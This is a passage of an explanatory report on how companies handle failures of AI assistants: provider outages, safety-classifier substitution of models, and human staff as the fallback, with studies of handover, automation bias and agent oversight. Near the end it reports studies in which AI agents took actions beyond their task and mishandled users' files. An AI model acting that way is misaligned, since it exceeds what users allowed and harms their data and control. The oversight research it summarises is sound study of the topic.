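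Access to several providers does not guarantee uninterrupted service, though. The coding tool Cursor uses models from more than one provider, and it also had problems that morning, which it attributed to the faults at Grok and Claude. CircleID adds that if a company's whole plan is to switch between a few outside providers, separate failures at the same time do it as much damage as a shared failure.

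### Backups inside a provider

A provider also needs its own fallbacks, and OpenAI's longest outages show how these can fall short. On 26 December 2024, a cloud provider's data centre lost power. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT access was restored after an outage on Thursday afternoon* identifies the provider as Microsoft. ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and many of OpenAI's APIs returned errors for more than 90% of requests. OpenAI (2024) explains that it had copies of its databases in other regions, but switching a whole region over required manual work by the cloud provider. The two companies moved some databases, but the size of OpenAI's systems slowed the work, and the services recovered fully only after the provider had restored the region. ChatGPT took 7 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

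The text completions API kept working, so a company whose assistant used it may have noticed nothing while millions of people could not open ChatGPT.

OpenAI promised to add a layer under its own control between its applications and the databases, so that it could switch much faster. Its reports do not state whether it finished this work, but the outage of 23 July 2026 gives some indication of its progress. That morning, a cloud provider's maintenance system wrongly removed network routes. After about an hour, OpenAI began to shift traffic away from the affected region without waiting for the provider to repair the network, but most of the recovery came when the provider reversed the change (OpenAI, 2026). The provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic then blocked legitimate requests and caused a second wave of errors. The incident lasted 6 hours and 42 minutes.

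The improvements OpenAI listed afterwards included wider coverage by several regions, more automatic shifting of traffic, and more tests of what happens when a region fails. Switching between regions was therefore still incomplete nineteen months after the power failure. The two cases are not directly comparable, because a lost database and a broken network need different remedies.

During the outage of 25 July, OpenAI (2026) reversed the faulty configuration within 51 minutes and set a block to prevent anyone from applying it again. A bug in the deployment system kept the block from working, and about an hour and a half later an automatic process restored the faulty configuration, causing a second disruption that lasted 34 minutes. Any company that rolls back a change by hand should check that its automatic updates don't restore it.

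### When the provider substitutes another model

Some providers also switch models for reasons other than an outage. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has safety filters called classifiers. When they flag a request in the chat product, such as one about developing malware, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

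The later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also have this kind of fallback. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it uses the fallback to support everyday work while limiting misuse. A less capable model can answer a risky question with less danger, so the user gets an answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic blocks some requests outright, such as attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning.

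For companies that use the API, however, a request that Fable 5 declines comes back as a refusal unless the developer has set up a substitute. The developer can name a model or choose a "default" setting, which takes less work but, like an alias, leaves the choice to Anthropic. Anthropic documents that it then picks a model according to the subject of the request. A company that wants to know which model might issue a refund should name the substitute itself.

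This mechanism doesn't protect against outages. Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers the switch, according to the testing software documentation of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The company has to build a separate switch for when a model is overloaded or broken. Opus 4.8 would have been a bad backup on 3 September, because it failed along with Fable 5 and was one of two affected models that had not recovered when most of the others had.

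Software may also fail to detect a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that a refusal arrives with code 200, which normally means success. A circuit breaker that counts error codes would therefore record the service as healthy while customers received no answers. To detect the refusal, the software must read the response field that gives the reason.

### What "with fallback" means in a test score

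Published rankings sometimes add "with fallback" to the name of a Claude model. The score then combines the answers of two models, because a substitute answered the tasks that the main model's classifiers blocked. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, found that the substitute, Opus 4.8, answered 9% of the questions in each of two knowledge tests of Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts the share in the firm's overall index at roughly 8%. It adds that evaluators had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring what a user would get.

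Whether a tester counts the substitute model's answers can change a score by several points. Suppose the main model answers 91% of the questions and gets 60% of those right, and the substitute gets 40% of the rest right. The score with fallback is 58.2%, but if the tester counts every blocked question as a failure, it is 54.6%. The score with fallback is the better guide for a company that will use the same fallback, if its customers ask similar questions. An electricity company's customers rarely ask about virology, so its assistant probably switches models far less often.

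### Who is told, and who has tested the substitute

Anthropic states that people who use Claude directly see a notice when a switch occurs, and that automatic switching is on unless they turn it off. Tech Jacks Solutions claims that Fable 5 at first switched silently and that Anthropic changed this on 11 June 2026 after an apology. That claim conflicts with the launch announcement, in which Anthropic promised to inform users every time, and accepting it would require stronger evidence.

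Customers of the refund assistant don't see the notice, because it appears only in Anthropic's own apps. In the API, only the company's software receives the information, so customers learn which model answered only if the company shows them. They probably don't need the model's name, but they should know if the assistant can no longer pay refunds and their request has to wait.

As with any backup model, only the company can test how well the substitute does this job. Suppose a customer asks for a refund because somebody has hacked her smart meter. The word "hacked" might lead a classifier to block the request, and a different model would then decide whether to pay her 180 euros. Such cases will be rare, but they will also be unusual, which makes an untested model more likely to make a mistake. The substitute should stay in read-only mode until the tests are done.

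### From records to a rehearsal

The electricity company can improve on the public records by sending each provider a harmless test request every minute, through the same API its assistant uses, and logging the results. After a year it will know how often its own requests failed and how often both providers failed together, though its estimate of the joint failure rate will still be imprecise. If it counts three joint failures, the long-run average could be anywhere between about 0.6 and 9 a year.

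Even a perfect record of outages would not show whether the company's own switch works. A rehearsal can show that, and the cases above suggest what to include:

- The main model rejects every request with code 429, although the company has not exceeded its limit.
- Replies take 40 seconds but arrive without an error.
- A refusal arrives marked as a success.
- All of the evening's traffic goes to the second provider, where the company's account may allow only a fraction of it.
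- An automatic update runs just after an engineer has rolled back a faulty setting.

Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, doubts that a second provider is always worth the trouble, because a company using an assistant must keep testing it with every model it might use. It suggests renting the same model from a second host instead. This avoids much of the testing and helps when one host's servers fail, but not when the model's developer makes a mistake that reaches every host. The company would also have to check that the two hosts don't use the same data centre.

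A single company can't rehearse the overload that occurs when thousands of others switch to the same backup, but it can pay the backup provider to reserve capacity. It should also rehearse for an evening when both models fail and only the fixed page and the staff on duty are left.

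## Studies and surveys of people as the fallback

The electricity company depends on its staff when both models fail, and also on ordinary days whenever the assistant refers a request to them. The plan works only if somebody is available, knows enough about the case and is more likely than the assistant to get it right. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, though more often in hospitals than in customer service.

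### How much work a wide fault creates

Suppose the refund assistant now receives 10,000 requests a day, up from 1,000, and each referral takes an employee 6 minutes. Twelve employees work eight-hour shifts, so four are on duty at any time.

| | Normal day | Wide fault |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests referred | 8% | 40% |
| Referred requests | 800 | 4,000 |
| Hours of work needed | 80 | 400 |
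| Hours available | 96 | 96 |
| Requests left at the end of the day | 0 | 3,040 |

One day of the fault leaves 304 hours of unfinished work. The staff have only 16 spare hours on a normal day, so they would need 19 days to catch up. The share of cases sent to people could also exceed 40%. In the earlier experiment on network attacks, a change in the data would have sent nearly every case to people, which for this company would mean up to 1,000 hours of work a day.

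Human help is scarcest when a fault affects many customers at once. The same fault may also disable the employees' tools. If the billing system is down, for example, they can't look up an account either. A silent fault creates the opposite problem, because the assistant refers no cases to employees.

A queue limit can keep waiting times tolerable. Four employees answer 40 requests an hour, so a customer who joins behind 20 others waits about half an hour. Once the queue is that long, the software can offer a form or a callback. Emergency reports should go to separate staff so that they don't wait behind refund requests.

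The company can also pause refund decisions until engineers have repaired the fault. Meanwhile, the software records each request and tells the customer when to expect an answer. Of the 4,000 referrals, 3,200 exist only because of the fault, so the repaired assistant can process most of them itself. This avoids most of the 19-day backlog. The request form has to ask about urgent deadlines.

The referral rate is a good trigger for this stop. An hour with 400 requests normally produces about 32 referrals. There would almost never be 60 by chance, and the fault in the table would produce 160.

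### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's self-driving taxis have a fallback similar to that of language-model assistants. A car that is unsure asks a remote employee and waits. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they got past more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

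Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later. Its 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that day, not all of them at dark traffic lights. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

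The remaining stops still required people to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called it 31 times and that one caller waited 53 minutes.

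Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, calling the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars send fewer requests. Waymo did not tell the city how many remote employees it has per car, so outsiders can't judge how large a surge those employees could handle.

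### Handover from chatbot to staff

The best evidence from customer service is a randomised field experiment at Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 680,676 chats by 647 workers in August 2024. For 17 days, 302 of the workers supervised an AI agent that handled some standard requests. These workers took over when software flagged a problem or when they saw fit. The other 345 handled every chat themselves.

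The agent started 11,069 chats, and people took over 65% of them. The table compares each group with similar chats that the second group of workers handled from start to finish.

| Who or what prompted the takeover | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: request beyond the agent's ability | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
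| Software: frustrated or doubtful customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker's own decision | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Human workers could thus make up for the agent's technical limits, though the chats became longer. They did much worse with customers who were already annoyed, replying more slowly, writing fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because workers give up on conversations that look beyond repair, and they recommend that people take over earlier.

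The company randomly assigned workers to the two groups, but it did not randomly assign chats to the rows of the table. Chats are in the second row because the customer became frustrated, while the comparison chats include many satisfied customers. Some of the gap would therefore exist even if the workers had tried just as hard. This objection does not apply to the last row, because chats without a takeover are the ones that went smoothly. Their ratings still fell by 0.86, although customers did not come back more often.

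The handover was also easier than in many companies, because each chat already had a supervisor who could watch it. An employee who hasn't seen the conversation has to read it first. The refund assistant should at least pass on the documents and account records it used, and hand over when a customer repeats a question, before the customer gets angry.

### Referred cases are harder than average

Employees who get 4% of all requests wrong may get a much higher share of referred requests wrong, because the assistant handles the easy ones itself. A company that uses the 4% figure to decide what to refer will then overestimate how accurate its staff are on those requests.

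Researchers have studied selective referral most thoroughly in medical imaging. CoDoC, a 2023 system, learned from a model's confidence scores when to accept the model's reading and when to leave the image to the usual clinical process. On British breast screening data, it reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that the same idea, applied to liver scans, reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

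In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI sorted breast screening images by risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read the images rated low or intermediate risk and two read the rest. About 90% of the images needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without AI. Because a person still looked at every image, the trial supports using AI to direct human attention but is weaker evidence for leaving easy cases to AI alone.

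In the British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced one of the two usual readers with AI and had 22 specialists settle 8,732 disputed cases from a sample of 50,000 women. According to the abstract, reproduced by cancer.fr (2026), overall accuracy was no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5%. The specialists correctly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it when it had flagged some women whose cancer was diagnosed only later. Referring a case to a person can therefore overturn a correct AI result as well as fix a wrong one.

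People are also slow to become available. Imperial College London reports that in related British research, the AI finished its reading after 17.7 minutes on average and the first human reader after 2.08 days.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made many of them wrong, so the size of the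 effect in a real clinic is uncertain.

Language models can have a similar effect even on people who have already chosen an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, then showed them a model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. No physicians reconsidered their answers without the model, so a second look alone may explain some of the gain.

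Physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when the model's sources didn't seem to support its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they did. The numbers are small, but the gap is too large to be chance. Likewise, if the refund assistant shows an employee last year's tariff sheet along with its calculation, she may be more likely to approve the wrong amount than if it had shown her no source.

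Other studies found less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists dropped a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, but corrected a wrong judgement in only 29. The advice therefore did slightly more harm than good on this measure. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for another look. Senior readers recalled only 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer, and dismissed over half of the flagged cases after looking at earlier images. They had information the AI lacked, which may be why they disagreed with it so readily.

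The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct an error when doing so took extra work.

For the refund assistant, the problem is worse than an average suggests, because the requests it refers to an employee are the ones it is most likely to get wrong. Suppose an employee working alone gets 88% of referred requests right, a correct suggestion raises this to 96%, and a wrong one lowers it to 60%. Seeing the assistant's answers would raise her accuracy to 92% if the assistant is right on 90% of these requests, but lower it to 82% if the assistant is right on only 60%. The company should therefore have her calculate a referred refund before she sees the assistant's figure.

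Even with AI help, a person may be less accurate than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on written cases with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together were not clearly better than AI alone. Written cases contain all the relevant information, which favours the model. At work, an employee can ring the customer or ask a colleague about an old contract, and a company that wants better decisions should give staff time to do so.

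### Loss of practice

Skill loss is the hardest of these effects to study, because it takes months or years to develop. Wang and colleagues name it as a risk for workers who only supervise an AI agent, but they didn't measure it. Their experiment lasted 17 days, and 94% of all chats still went to people from the start, so the workers had plenty of practice.

The refund assistant's staff would get less practice. They would see disputed meter readings every day but hardly any ordinary refunds, which they would have to handle in a wide fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes regular exercises without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. If each of the 12 employees calculated ten ordinary refunds a week by hand, it would take 12 hours in total, less than 2% of their working time.

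These exercises would also let the company separate the three effects. The percentages below are invented.

| Test | Correct | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen requests, assistant's answer hidden | 96% | Starting point |
| Referred requests, answer hidden | 88% | Difficulty: 8 points |
| Referred requests, answer shown | 82% | Influence of the answer: 6 points |
| Randomly chosen requests a year later, answer hidden | 92% | Lost skill: 4 points, if the staff and the requests are comparable |

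The company needs about 550 randomly assigned referred requests in each group to detect the difference between 88% and 82%. It refers that many in less than two days. Without such a test, a manager who sees 82% might send the staff on a course when hiding the assistant's answer would work better.

### What companies report about their own practice

*Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed survey of working agents. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Of those responses, 86 concerned systems in use or in a pilot phase. They recruited respondents through a conference, a meetup, an online course on agents and professional networks. Respondents could skip any question.

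One question was "how many steps or cycles can execute autonomously until user input is required?" Of the 60 who answered for such systems, 68% chose ten or fewer, and 47% chose four or fewer. Most of these agents therefore work in short stretches, but the answers don't measure how often they hand a case to a person because something is wrong, since "user input" can also be the user's next question.

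Developers also reported which methods already in their system gave them confidence in the quality of its output. Human checks were the most common (74%), followed by a second language model as judge (52%) and fixed rules (42%). Only 31 people answered, so even in a random sample the true share for human checks could be from about 57% to 86%. The question also covered checks in daily use, so it doesn't measure testing before release. The interviews are more informative about such testing, since 15 of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers and relied on feedback, monitoring and comparing versions with real users.

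Teams that used a language model as a judge sent low-confidence answers to experts, and some also had people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Human review suits many of these systems because they don't need to respond quickly. Two thirds of the survey's respondents accept response times of minutes or longer, though a customer in a chat expects an answer sooner.

Fewer people seem to know how to stop a system. ISACA (2026), an association for auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 professionals in these and related fields. It found that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% believed it would take up to an hour and 7% thought it would take longer. According to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026), 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process.

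An auditor who doesn't know the answer may have a colleague who does, so the 56% figure doesn't measure how many organisations lack an off switch. Respondents may also believe that a shutdown takes an hour without anyone having timed one. Pan and colleagues' respondents can likewise report that an expert reviews each answer, but not how many errors the expert misses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards their own contacts, and they don't offer the percentages as estimates for all agents.

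### Human review as safeguard and as formality

The alternatives to human review are often worse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided whether to allow each of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond its task. They refused about 60% of the excessive ones. Rules that users had written in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of this behaviour in the initial sample of 94 people. Alibaba's workers also kept up service quality on requests that an agent could not solve.

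But the same participants approved the other 40%, and approval tends to become a habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often, so experience doesn't simply make people careless.

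When reviewers don't have time to check properly, review mainly shifts the blame to them. Suppose the electricity company made one clerk approve all 3,000 refunds a day. She would have about ten seconds for each, not enough to open the contract, yet the records would show that she authorised every wrong payment. Checking a day's refunds properly, at 6 minutes each, would take 300 hours. The payment guard and random checks described earlier protect the company better and leave the clerk time for doubtful refunds. Her pay should not depend on how many she approves.

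The company can test how well her review catches errors by occasionally adding a wrong refund from a test account. If she stops 12 of 20, the best estimate is that she catches 60% of such errors, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 81%.
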